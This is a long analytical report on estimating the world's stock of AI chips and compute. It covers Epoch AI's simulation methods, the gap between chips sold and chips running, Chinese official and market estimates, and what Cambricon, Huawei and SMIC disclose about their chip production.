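Epoch AI calculates many of its ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. Its researchers choose a range for each uncertain input, and a computer picks a random value from each range and calculates the chip count. The computer repeats this many times (10,000 in Epoch AI's model of chip components). The middle result becomes the central estimate, and the 90 percent interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent of results.

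After Amazon's disclosure, Epoch AI ran such a simulation on the evidence from the two campuses, setting aside what Amazon had disclosed about the total:

total = chips at the two campuses ÷ (campuses' share of Anthropic's chips × Anthropic's share of all chips)

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Chips at the Indiana campus | 500,000 to 1 million |
| Chips at the Mississippi campus | 190,000 to 540,000 |
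| Campuses' share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips | 70% to 85% |
| Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips | 60% to 90% |

The total is about 900,000 chips if every input is set to the end of its range that gives the fewest chips, and about 3.7 million if every input is set to the end that gives the most. Such combinations are rare, so the simulation gave a narrower interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million, with a central estimate of 1.9 million. Amazon's number is within this interval, but near the bottom.

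A simulation accounts only for the uncertainty that researchers build into it. If a chip's true price lies outside the chosen range, running the simulation more times will not correct the error. Choosing the ranges takes judgment, and Epoch AI calls its own widening of one Blackwell price range "somewhat unprincipled". The simulation's range of results can also be too narrow if it treats inputs as independent when they depend on the same analyst's work.

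The world total is less uncertain than most of its parts because an overestimate for one chip can offset an underestimate for another. The total also depends mainly on Nvidia's chips, and Epoch AI's combined count of those was only about 2.3 percent below the company's own figure. One H100 has the computing power of about 1.5 Trainium2 chips, so the Trainium2 error of 1.1 million chips equals about 730,000 H100-equivalents, only 5 percent of the 15 million in Epoch AI's first world total.

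As a further check, Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* calculates how much memory and packaging all the chips in its database would need, and compares the result with other analysts' estimates of supply. In simulations for 2025, the chips almost never needed more packaging than the industry could provide, and they needed more memory than it could provide about 5 percent of the time. The total is therefore unlikely to be far too high, but the check is too coarse to catch an error in one of the smaller chip families. For example, each Trainium2 has about 96 gigabytes of memory, so 1.1 million extra chips would need about 106 million gigabytes, roughly a fifth of what Nvidia's chips needed in the October 2026 quarter alone.

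### The world total and its growth

The total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents dates from January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. At full power, those chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption. The data centers housing them would need roughly twice as much power as the chips alone.

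By the summer, Epoch AI put the cumulative total at about 20 million H100-equivalents, more than half of them sold in 2025. It had already used 20 million in May as its estimate of sales through the end of 2025, so the increase of 5 million probably comes from adding late-2025 sales and revising older figures. It does not mean that companies bought that many in the first half of 2026.

Emberson calculated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's compute stock had grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. The 90 percent interval is 2.7 to 4.1, or a doubling every six to eight months.

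Growth has since slowed. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales continue to grow at that rate, growth in the total stock of computing power will also settle at about 2.5-fold a year. Some evidence points to a further slowdown, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that this slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia recorded no revenue from Vera Rubin, its next generation, until the October 2026 quarter.

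At these growth rates, sales would rise roughly 2.5-fold, from 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025 to 25 million in 2026. The stock would then have been about 36 million at the end of September and would reach about 45 million by the end of December.

Company reports from the middle of the year support this estimate. At that growth rate, chip designers would have sold about 6 million H100-equivalents from May through July. Nvidia sold an estimated 1.4 million to 1.8 million B300-class chips in those months, equal to 3.5 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents at 2.5 per chip. Broadcom's TPUs add 2 million. The total is 5.5 million to 6.5 million before counting Amazon, AMD and the Chinese designers, so 45 million may be slightly low.

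H100-equivalents also understate how quickly the chips' usefulness is growing. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that the world's peak computing power grew 2.6× in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6×. Newer chips have improved more at this work than their peak arithmetic speed suggests. Two countries with equal totals in H100-equivalents could therefore have quite different capacities to run agents if one had newer chips.

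### Chips sold and chips running

Epoch AI counts a chip once the designer has delivered it, but the owner may not yet have a building or enough electricity for it. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 13 million if it takes two. Broadcom's Tan has also wondered whether the chips Broadcom ships will be "deployed on a timely basis" (quoted in Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*).

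Technology commentator Ed Zitron (2026) argues in *Where're All The AI Chips?* that the delay is much longer, that most GPUs are sitting in storage, and that buyers take years to install them. His main evidence concerns Microsoft. A source familiar with the company's capacity told Zitron and The Guardian that Microsoft had about 2.2 million chips. Zitron calculates that the GPUs in operation cost around $50 billion and provide about 2 gigawatts of capacity. Bloomberg separately reported that only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts were centered on AI chips.

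Nvidia's accounts can be used to test this. Its compute revenue from February 2024 to July 2026 was roughly $395 billion, assuming about $50 billion for the quarter that ended in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024 and 2025. If Microsoft kept that share, it bought about $83 billion of chips and related hardware, and $50 billion in operation would be 60 percent of that. The other $33 billion equals what Microsoft would have bought in the last seven or eight months. Including its purchases before February 2024 would lengthen the implied delay between purchase and operation to about 11 months.

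These figures support a delay longer than the single quarter in Epoch AI's scenario, but not one of years. They may overstate the delay, because Zitron could not confirm whether the count included chips set aside for OpenAI. The power figure is also unclear, because 2 gigawatts divided among 2.2 million chips is about 900 watts each, while an H100 with its share of the server draws about 1,450 watts. Either the 2 gigawatts leaves out the rest of the servers, or the 2.2 million includes many smaller chips.

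### Retired chips and missing makers

Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that owners have scrapped, but this has little effect on its total. If the stock grew 3.3-fold each year, it was about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. Even if owners had scrapped all of those chips by the end of 2025, the total at that point would be only 9 percent lower.

Leaving out some chip designers could cause an error of similar size. Epoch AI believes the designers it does not track account for less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power. It bases this on limited research into each company, evidence from memory and packaging supplies, and a judgment that any large seller would have attracted more attention.

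Meta, one of the missing designers, disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, but most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Intel aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 in rated performance. It then wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory, so it probably sold far fewer. Microsoft's Maia and the chips of startups such as Cerebras are harder to judge because so little information about them is public.

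### Where the chips are and who uses them

A worldwide sales total doesn't show which country the chips are in. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a separate database, launched in October 2026, that uses customs records to estimate this. The database puts 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made in China. The US figure is almost the same as the 71 percent that five US companies own, but the two measure different things because those companies also run data centers abroad and other firms own some of the chips in the United States.

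Smuggled chips are a problem for all these counts. Smugglers are unlikely to declare AI chips when they enter China, so customs records alone would place the chips in the last country that recorded their arrival. Epoch AI left smuggled chips out of its first ownership estimates. It later estimated that the chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 equaled up to 8 percent of the world total at the end of 2025.

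Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. Epoch AI notes that US export controls generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing power abroad, with some restrictions. Its smuggling estimate does not include this rented computing power. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis described ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He also pointed to Malaysia, which had added around 3 gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years.

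If Oracle bought Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data center and rented them to ByteDance, for example, a count by owner would list the chips as American and a count by imports would list them as Malaysian. Only a count by user would show that a Chinese company was using them. Epoch AI's estimates by user cover five developers, all American, so they do not show how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad.

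## What do Chinese analysts learn from Western disclosures?

Chinese investors get the figures behind these counts almost as soon as American investors do, and Chinese-language research uses them to forecast chips and server racks. An institute under China's industry ministry also estimates US computing power, but it counts servers instead of chips and gives China a much larger share of the world total than Epoch AI does. There is no public evidence that the Chinese state itself counts US chips from company reports, although it could easily do so.

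### The first four hours

Nvidia released its October-quarter results after US markets closed on November 17, 2026. At 4:20 p.m. in New York, or 5:20 the next morning in Beijing, 新浪财经's *英伟达三季度营收1158亿美元，季环比增长20.3%、同比增长103.1%* (2026) reported Nvidia's revenue from hyperscalers, other data center customers and edge computing. It also split Nvidia's total revenue into $106.0 billion for "compute and networking" and $9.8 billion for graphics. Nvidia has stopped announcing compute revenue, and the $106.0 billion figure can't replace it because it combines chips with networking equipment.

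Xinhua, the state news agency, followed at 6:29 with *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At 7:05, 东方财富网 added in *英伟达第三财季数据中心营收1076亿美元 同比增长110%* (2026) that hyperscaler revenue had grown 71 percent in a year and revenue from other data center customers had grown 195 percent. By 9:06, it had published a slightly abridged, AI-assisted Chinese translation of the earnings call.

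The translation included several details that help estimate who uses the chips. Kress expected the leading AI laboratories to account for about 15 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue this year, which would be close to $60 billion if "this year" means fiscal 2027. Cloud companies' order backlog had grown from $2 trillion to $2.5 trillion in three months. Analysts also need rental prices to convert cloud spending into computing power. The B300's rental price had risen more than 60 percent since its launch, and some customers had renewed Hopper contracts at twice the original price.

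### From packaging capacity to chips

Mainland brokerages mostly use these reports to value shares. Huatai Securities sent analysts to TSMC's results meeting in Taipei on January 15, 2026, and published its note the next day. 华泰研究 (2026) focused on how much TSMC had raised its forecast for AI accelerator revenue. At the new growth rate, that revenue would grow about 9.5-fold over the five years to 2029, compared with 6.4-fold at the previous rate of about 45 percent a year. Huatai raised its target price for TSMC's US-traded shares from $370 to $440.

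Mainland analysts also look for suppliers that will profit from Nvidia's growth. After Nvidia's August results, 科创板日报's *Vera Rubin将成英伟达核心增长引擎！产业链增量价值兑现在即 机构看好三条主线* (2026) reported that Sinolink Securities favored makers of server racks, circuit boards and optical connections. 证券时报's *中信建投：Vera Rubin将驱动又一轮AIDC电源上升周期* reported CSC Financial's forecast that Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform would drive another upturn in power supplies for AI data centers.

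Some of the most detailed chip forecasts available in Chinese come from Taiwanese and international firms. KGI, a Taiwanese brokerage, models how TSMC divides its CoWoS packaging capacity among customers. The March 2026 update, KGI's *CoWoS 產能預估有進一步上修的空間* (2026), works in three steps:

1. **Capacity.** KGI's supply-chain contacts suggested that TSMC would switch part of a planned factory to CoWoS from another packaging method. KGI therefore raised its forecast for the end of 2027 from 155,000 wafers a month to 170,000.
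2. **Customers.** Demand far exceeds capacity, so KGI divides up what TSMC can supply. It added 100,000 wafers each to its 2027 forecasts for Nvidia and Broadcom, and a smaller number for the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek.
3. **Chip models.** The newest high-bandwidth memory, HBM4, was scarce, so KGI lowered the Rubin generation's share of Nvidia's shipments.

Converting wafers into GPUs requires an estimate of how many GPUs each wafer yields. According to 环球网's *瑞银报告:英伟达 2026 年 CoWoS 晶圆需求同比涨 40% 台积电产能难满足*, UBS forecast in October 2025 that Nvidia would need 678,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026 and produce more than 7.4 million GPUs, or about 11 per wafer. At that rate, KGI's extra 100,000 wafers would give Nvidia about 1.1 million more GPUs in 2027. The increase would be smaller if Nvidia's packages grew.

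KGI's revision is hard to reconcile with its own capacity figure. An extra 15,000 wafers a month would add at most 180,000 wafers in 2027, and only if TSMC added all the capacity in January. KGI (2026) expects most of the expansion in the second half of that year, yet it forecasts 200,000 more wafers in 2027 for Nvidia and Broadcom alone. The rest would have to come from faster expansion earlier on, outside packaging companies or other customers' allocations.

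The UBS forecast fits other evidence better. Hou and Cai (2025) put total CoWoS capacity in 2026 at 1.25 million wafers in *TSMC*, a note from the research firm Bernstein that circulates on a Chinese research platform. Nvidia's 678,000 wafers would be 54 percent of that capacity. Over nine months, UBS's forecast comes to about 5.6 million chips, slightly above the 4.2 million to 5.3 million that Nvidia's revenue implies for February to October 2026.

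### Racks, buyers and future orders

Chinese readers can also estimate Nvidia's output from forecasts of server racks, which include more detail about buyers. In *受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%*, 杨 (2026) reported on November 30 that the Japanese bank Nomura expected Nvidia's partners to ship 60,000 of its 72-chip racks in 2026, which would hold 4.3 million chips. Nvidia also sells chips in smaller servers, so its total should be higher.

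The Taiwanese research firm TrendForce expects the racks to bring in more than $710 billion in 2027, up 214 percent from 2026, according to 金融界's *集邦咨询：英伟达(NVDA.US)AI机柜产品世代交替* (2026). That implies about $226 billion in 2026, or $3.8 million for each of the 60,000 racks Nomura forecasts. This is a little above SemiAnalysis's estimate for racks of the older B200, so the two forecasts for 2026 are compatible.

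Their forecasts differ more for 2027. TrendForce expects rack shipments to grow by at least 50 percent, which would mean at least 90,000 racks if applied to Nomura's 2026 figure, while Nomura forecasts 75,000. Both expect revenue to rise much faster than shipments because Vera Rubin racks cost about twice as much as current ones.

Parts shortages also make the timing uncertain. 杨 reported that Nomura had cut its forecast for the 2026 supply of Rubin chips from 2.02 million to 1.63 million. The lower forecast is still about nine times the rough estimate of 175,000 for Nvidia's October quarter. Many of the chips would presumably go into racks that customers receive in 2027.

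TrendForce estimates that the five largest North American cloud companies will buy 60 percent of Nvidia's racks in 2026, down from about 70 percent in 2025, as Elon Musk's companies and CoreWeave buy more. Nomura expects SpaceX and the neoclouds to buy 55 to 60 percent in 2027, which would leave the big cloud companies with less than half. Nomura's forecast relies on the buyers' building plans, including about 7 gigawatts of new computing capacity for SpaceX. Problems with power, financing or construction could delay those plans.

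Chinese analysts can also learn about some individual sites. In its summary of TrendForce's research, 金融界 described the Ohio campus where OpenAI will rent 8 gigawatts of computing capacity. It named SB Energy as the builder, owner and operator, and Nvidia as the only supplier of computing hardware. Nvidia has also guaranteed the value of the first 4.25 gigawatts, with its payments capped at $105 billion. Readers in China can therefore learn these details before most of the campus's chips exist.

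Companies disclose such detail mainly when they have a reason to publicize a project or must explain a large financial risk. A Chinese trade association compiled many examples in *全球重点区域算力竞争态势分析报告* (2025), a report on computing power around the world. Its US chapter covers the spending plans of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta, and describes an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Trainium chips in Oregon and a Google data center in Oklahoma with room for 100,000 TPUs.

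Chinese analysts can use the disclosures to estimate total US-aligned output to within a few tens of percent, follow its growth each quarter, identify the main owners and see roughly what they have ordered for the next year or two. The disclosures don't let them list every site, tell what a particular cluster is doing or pick out a secret program that bought its servers through an ordinary reseller.

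### The official comparison of US and Chinese computing

The main Chinese estimates of national computing power come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). CSET, a Georgetown University research center, identifies CAICT as a think tank under China's industry ministry. CAICT's "blue book" on computing power, *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书* (January 2025), gives data for 2023 and measures computing power in EFLOPS, or billions of billions of calculations per second.

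| 2023 | World total | US share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers | 497 EFLOPS | 36% | 28% |
| AI servers | 875 EFLOPS | 43% | 33% |
| Supercomputers | 25 EFLOPS | 54% | 20% |
| All computing | 1,397 EFLOPS | 41% | 31% |

For AI servers, CAICT adds up six years of shipments:

AI computing power = sum over six years of (AI servers shipped × average computing power of an AI server that year)

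The shipment figures come from market research firms, including IDC, Gartner and TrendForce. CAICT therefore uses company disclosures only indirectly, to the extent that those firms rely on them.

CAICT's estimates of each country's share of AI computing power are very different from Epoch AI's, which put 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China. CAICT's older data explains part of the gap. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world's compute stock grew about elevenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so most of today's chips did not exist when CAICT's data ended. US export controls also limited China's access to the best new chips.

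An AI server may hold eight of Nvidia's best chips or a few much weaker ones, so servers differ enormously in H100-equivalents. CAICT's formula accounts for this only if it uses a separate average of computing power per server for each country, and the blue book does not specify whether it does. If CAICT applied a worldwide average to Chinese servers with weaker chips, it overstated China's share. CAICT also reported that the United States overtook China in AI computing in 2023, so its earlier estimates must have put China ahead.

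CAICT's total cannot be converted directly into H100s, because CAICT measures AI servers by their speed at 16-bit arithmetic and then converts the result to 32-bit without giving the conversion rate. An H100 can perform about one million billion 16-bit calculations per second, or 0.001 EFLOPS. If CAICT counted two 16-bit calculations as one 32-bit calculation, its world total for AI would equal about 1.8 million H100s, almost exactly what Epoch AI's growth rate implies for the end of 2023. If it counted eight as one, the total would equal 7 million.

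A rate near eight is plausible, because official Chinese statistics rose about eightfold in early 2025. China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025) reported the industry ministry's figure of 90 EFLOPS of AI computing at the end of 2024. *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, 2025) reported the ministry's figure of 748 EFLOPS for the first quarter of 2025. China can't have installed that much in three months, so the ministry probably switched from 32-bit to 16-bit figures.

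The newer official Chinese statistics are much closer to Epoch AI's estimates, which are made largely from company accounts. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) cites National Data Administration figures that put China's AI computing power at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. If these are 16-bit figures, they equal about 1.6 million H100s, or 8 percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide. That is about the same share as Epoch AI estimates for China. The agreement depends on the assumption about units, but it is better evidence of China's current position than CAICT's 33 percent.

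Another weakness of CAICT's reliance on market research is that research firms can be slow to catch up with company accounts. IDC (2025) forecast that worldwide AI server sales would total $158.7 billion in 2025. Nvidia's data center revenue alone reached $131.4 billion between February and October of that year, so the forecast was almost certainly too low. IDC also expected China to have 1,037 EFLOPS of AI computing power in 2025, about a third less than the official figure.

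Other organizations can also introduce errors when they reuse the numbers. The trade association's report on computing power around the world takes its world total from CAICT but gives China's share of all computing power as 33 percent. The blue book puts that share at 31 percent and gives 33 percent as China's share of AI servers.

CAICT has since adopted some of the language of US company announcements. Its annual report on the AI industry, *人工智能产业发展研究报告* (2026), describes AI infrastructure as having entered a "gigawatt-level" stage of competition. Power capacity would be a more useful basis for comparison than servers, because OpenAI, CoreWeave and SpaceX all disclose it.

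### Use by the Chinese state

There is good evidence that Chinese investors, financial media and research institutes follow Western disclosures. Universities also follow Western trackers. Stanford released its annual AI Index on April 13, 2026, and Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026) summarized it three days later.

The clearest link to government comes from CCID (赛迪智库), another think tank under the industry ministry. It translated a US chip industry association's report, *2025 年美国半导体产业现状* (2025), and a Harvard ranking of countries' technological strength, *2025 年关键与新兴技术指数报告* (2025). In both, the translators wrote that they hoped to help China's "relevant departments", and the Commerce Ministry's website hosts copies. This is evidence that a state think tank prepares public Western research for officials. But neither translation is a count of AI chips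 from company filings, and the chip industry report covers topics such as the US share of world chip sales and manufacturing.

There is no direct evidence that a Chinese ministry, the military or an intelligence service makes such a count. It is still reasonable to infer that some part of the state makes or receives one, because the reports are free, Chinese media translate the important parts within hours, and the subject matters to a government that faces US export controls on chips.

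Some Chinese research on the subject may also be restricted. The cover of a 2025 Bank of China study comparing AI in China and the United States lists three levels of access for the state-owned bank's research: public, bank-wide and "internal reference material". The bank marked this study public. A chip count written for officials would probably be restricted, so the lack of a public one is only weak evidence that none exists.

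## What do Chinese companies disclose, and what do they leave out?

Unlike Nvidia, the Beijing chip designer Cambricon publishes how many chips it makes and sells each year. Huawei makes far more AI chips than Cambricon but publishes no count, and outside estimates of its 2025 output range from 200,000 to about 805,000. The foundry SMIC and the listed cloud companies publish their revenue and spending, but disclose little about how much of either relates to AI chips.

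### How many chips Cambricon sells

Cambricon's annual report for 2025 gives physical volumes in a single line. The company produced 127,673 chips and circuit boards, sold 117,436, and had 857,057 in stock at the end of the year.

Cambricon publishes these figures because of a rule in 中国证监会's *公开发行证券的公司信息披露内容与格式准则第2号* (2017), the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) standard for annual reports by companies listed on mainland exchanges. Article 27 requires any company that earns more from goods than from services to report how much it produced, sold and held in stock. If a figure changes by 30 percent or more in a year, the company must explain why. The CSRC has revised the standard since 2017, but Cambricon's report for 2025 still follows this pattern.

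The rule covers manufacturers of every kind, and it asks for volumes by industry, not by product. Cambricon can therefore combine a powerful data center processor and a small chip for a camera in the same total. Epoch AI separates them with the revenue figures, which Cambricon does report by product line:

1. **Volumes in 2024.** The report gives growth rates, so the previous year's figures follow by division. Cambricon produced about 25,000 units in 2024 and sold about 38,900.
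2. **Data center chips in 2024.** Epoch AI assumes that the 25,042 units produced were all Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main data center chip, and that Cambricon sold them the same year. The other 13,901 units sold must then have been "edge" chips, small processors for devices outside data centers.
3. **Price of an edge chip.** Edge products brought in 6.54 million yuan in 2024, or about 471 yuan per chip.
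4. **Edge chips in 2025.** Edge revenue fell to 3.39 million yuan. At the same price, that is about 7,200 chips.
5. **Siyuan 590s in 2025.** Subtracting the edge chips from the 117,436 units sold leaves 110,232.
6. **Price of a Siyuan 590.** The data center product line brought in 6.48 billion yuan, or about 58,760 yuan ($8,500) per chip.

Under the second step, Cambricon sold 13,901 more units in 2024 than it made. It could easily have supplied the edge chips from inventory, since it had about 850,000 units in stock at the end of that year. Epoch AI also cites independent estimates of 25,000 to 26,000 Siyuan 590s for 2024, close to its own figure.

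The 2025 estimate is also unlikely to be far off, because Cambricon can't have sold more Siyuan 590s than the 117,436 units it sold in total. If edge chips cost half as much as Epoch AI assumes, Cambricon sold about 14,400 of them and 103,000 Siyuan 590s. The likely range is about 103,000 to 117,000 Siyuan 590s, a spread of 14 percent, compared with the 29 percent spread that uncertainty about price alone produced for Nvidia's sales in the spring of 2026.

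Cambricon's count is still ambiguous because the company counts chips and boards together as "pieces", and a board can carry more than one chip. If some of its boards did, there would be more processors than pieces. Counting Nvidia's Blackwell dies caused similar confusion.

The price seems reasonable, since press reports in September 2025 put the market price of a Siyuan 590 at 60,000 to 80,000 yuan, and large customers usually pay less. The average price was 26 percent higher than in 2024. Epoch AI suggests that ByteDance, the likely main buyer in 2024, got a discount for buying an unproven chip. In 2025 the US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, which left Chinese companies with fewer alternatives.

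Analysts know the performance of Nvidia's chips well but have to estimate how many it sold, while for Cambricon the number sold is more certain than the performance. Epoch AI rates a Siyuan 590 at 0.26 H100-equivalents, using a published figure for 8-bit arithmetic that it considers uncertain. A published figure for 16-bit arithmetic would put the chip at about 0.35. These ratings put Cambricon's 2025 sales at between 29,000 and 39,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the computing power Nvidia sold every day in the spring of 2026.

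### Stock, costs and customers

Cambricon's stock of 857,057 units was more than seven times the number it sold in 2025, but the company's accounts show that it was not a huge reserve of AI chips. Cambricon's data center products cost 2.9 billion yuan to produce in 2025, or about 26,300 yuan for each Siyuan 590 sold. At that cost, the stock would be worth 22.6 billion yuan, but Cambricon valued its whole inventory, including raw materials, at 4.9 billion. Most of the stock is probably cheap edge chips, along with older models that have lost nearly all their value.

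The three volume figures also don't quite balance. Cambricon produced 10,237 more units than it sold, but its stock grew by only about 5,400. It may have used the rest in its own computers, given them out as samples or scrapped them.

Mainland companies must also break down their production costs, although the standard lets them give only the largest item if the rest would reveal commercial secrets. Cambricon reported four items for each Siyuan 590: about 13,300 yuan for direct materials, 3,100 for packaging and testing, 1,000 for manufacturing overhead and 8,900 for other materials. These averages include some complete servers, which Cambricon reports in the same product line, so the chip alone probably costs less. The table doesn't list memory separately. Still, it gives reported costs, whereas Epoch AI had to estimate comparable costs for Nvidia's B200 by adding up the prices of its parts.

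Cambricon did not name its customers. The CSRC standard requires companies to disclose the combined share of their five largest customers but only encourages them to give names. Cambricon's top five provided 5.76 billion yuan, or 88.66 percent of revenue. Its report also gives separate amounts for four of them, under a heading for cases where new customers enter the top five or a company relies heavily on a few buyers. It gives no amount for the third largest, which Cambricon describes as a long-term partner, but readers can calculate it by subtracting the other four from the total.

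| Customer | Purchases in 2025 | Share of revenue | Siyuan 590s at the average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 1.70 billion yuan | 26% | 29,000 |
| Second | 1.40 billion yuan | 22% | 24,000 |
| Third (by subtraction) | 1.24 billion yuan | 19% | 21,000 |
| Fourth | 0.76 billion yuan | 12% | 13,000 |
| Fifth | 0.65 billion yuan | 10% | 11,000 |

The last column is approximate, since large buyers may pay less than average and some may buy whole servers. Some of these customers may be server makers that resell the chips. Cambricon combines customers that belong to the same owner, but CSRC rules do not require it to combine those whose only link is a shared state asset agency. Two state-owned telephone companies that each bought chips would appear as separate customers, and the state's total purchases would not be visible.

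The location of Cambricon's chips is much clearer than that of Nvidia's. Cambricon's sales outside mainland China came to 67,082 yuan in 2025, about the price of one Siyuan 590. It made 99 percent of its sales directly to customers.

Cambricon's purchases give some idea of its future production. It bought 4.2 billion yuan of supplies, 55 percent of its purchases, from a single unnamed company, most likely SMIC, which manufactures the Siyuan 590. Its purchases totaled about 7.6 billion yuan, far more than the 2.9 billion it cost to make what it sold, so it was clearly preparing to grow. Bloomberg reported a target of 500,000 chips for 2026. Cambricon's inventory at the start of that year would have covered the cost of at most 190,000 Siyuan 590s, so meeting the target depended on how much it could buy during the year. Its next annual report, due by the end of April 2027, should show how close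 it came.

### Huawei's annual report and chip roadmap

Huawei is an unlisted company owned by its employees. Because it is unlisted, the CSRC's annual report standard does not apply to it, and it has no duty to disclose how many chips it makes. It publishes an annual report anyway. According to TechNode's *Huawei highlights AI HarmonyOS and auto momentum* (2026), Huawei had revenue of 880.9 billion yuan and net profit of 68 billion in 2025, and spent a record 192.3 billion on research and development.

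Huawei published counts for its operating system but was much vaguer about its AI hardware. It reported that more than 36 million devices ran the latest versions of HarmonyOS and that more than 10 million developers had registered to write software for it. TechNode's summary includes no sales figures for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, only a statement that the computing business had continued to benefit from opportunities in AI.

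Huawei's division for telecommunications and computing equipment, which includes Ascend, is too broad for its revenue to settle any of the disagreements about how many Ascend chips Huawei makes. The division brought in about 370 billion yuan in 2024, mostly from other products, such as mobile network equipment. If an Ascend chip cost twice as much as a Siyuan 590 did in 2025, that revenue would set an upper limit of 3.1 million chips, about seven times what analysts think Huawei made that year.

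Huawei gives more detail about its planned chips. In September 2025, it announced that versions of the Ascend 950 would appear in early and late 2026, followed by the 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. It gave each chip's speed and memory but no production volumes.

The roadmap is still useful for converting chip counts into computing power. Huawei rated the 950 at one million billion 8-bit calculations per second, about half the speed of an H100. Epoch AI rates the older 910C at about 0.77 H100-equivalents. Multiplying 2026 shipments of the 950 by the 910C's rating would therefore overstate their computing power by about 50 percent. This mistake is easy to make because newer chips are usually faster than the ones they replace.

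### Rival estimates of Huawei's output

Huawei doesn't publish its AI chip sales, so Epoch AI bases its figures on other analysts' estimates. For 2024, Bernstein and SemiAnalysis each estimated 450,000 of the 910B, then Huawei's main AI chip. The Chinese news site 36Kr reported about 400,000, while the Financial Times gave a much lower figure of 200,000. The 910C was just entering production, with about 50,000 made.

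The estimates for 2025 differ much more. The last column of the table converts them to H100-equivalents using the average ratings in Epoch AI's model, about 0.35 for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C.

| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | not given | not given | 200,000 | 70,000–154,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
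| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 560,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |

Bernstein's and SemiAnalysis's totals are only 15 percent apart, but SemiAnalysis's estimate of computing power is over 40 percent higher because it expected far more of the chips to be the stronger model, the 910C. Bloomberg's report is closer to Bernstein's estimate of the mix. It put 910C production at about 300,000 in 2025, with plans to double that in 2026, so Huawei would only have reached SemiAnalysis's 2025 figure a year later.

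The Commerce Department's figure may be so low because it covers only chips made entirely within China, as Epoch AI suggests. Huawei had also obtained TSMC dies through intermediaries before the United States tightened its export controls. A chip that Huawei finished in 2025 with a stockpiled TSMC die would count toward Huawei's output but not toward what Chinese factories can produce.

This explanation would require a large stockpile. A 910C contains two dies and a 910B contains one, so SemiAnalysis's estimate implies about 1.46 million dies in a year. The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips implies at most 400,000. If both are right, more than a million dies came from outside China's own supply chain or from earlier production. In that case, an estimate of 800,000 chips in 2025 would be a poor guide to what Huawei could make after the stockpile ran out.

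Huawei also relied on imported high-bandwidth memory, which further complicates the forecasts because a die without memory is not a working AI chip. Estimates based on the supply of dies could include chips that Huawei was unable to finish, and estimates based on customers' orders could include chips that it delivered later.

Epoch AI gives the most weight to SemiAnalysis, because that firm specializes in semiconductors and published a much more detailed analysis. The other figures are known mainly from brief press reports. This is sensible, but it makes the estimate depend on one firm's work. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for 2025, 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents, excludes the roughly 390,000 implied by Bernstein's numbers. Given the error over Amazon's Trainium2, a more cautious range would be a factor of two in each direction, or about 265,000 to 1.06 million.

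Sources other than company accounts, such as Epoch AI's satellite study of Huawei's Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia, can show how much computing power is at one site, but they can't replace a national sales figure.

### SMIC and newly listed chip designers

SMIC's accounts could in principle help settle the argument about Huawei, as TSMC's accounts help check Nvidia's figures. SMIC is China's leading foundry and is listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai. It reports its revenue, wafer shipments and factory utilization every quarter.

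But SMIC no longer reports the most useful detail, the share of its revenue from each process generation. It stopped in 2022 and now splits wafer revenue by wafer diameter, which is the same for AI chips and many simpler chips. Outsiders therefore can't see whether revenue from SMIC's most advanced process is rising, as they still can with TSMC.

Because SMIC is listed in Shanghai, it is subject to the same rule as Cambricon and must report how many wafers it produces and sells. Under the CSRC standard, a company listed both at home and abroad must follow the rules of whichever market requires fuller disclosure. But a wafer of Ascend dies counts the same as a wafer of chips for household appliances. Readers therefore can't tell from the total how many AI chips SMIC makes, although they could rule out a claim that required more wafers than the company produced.

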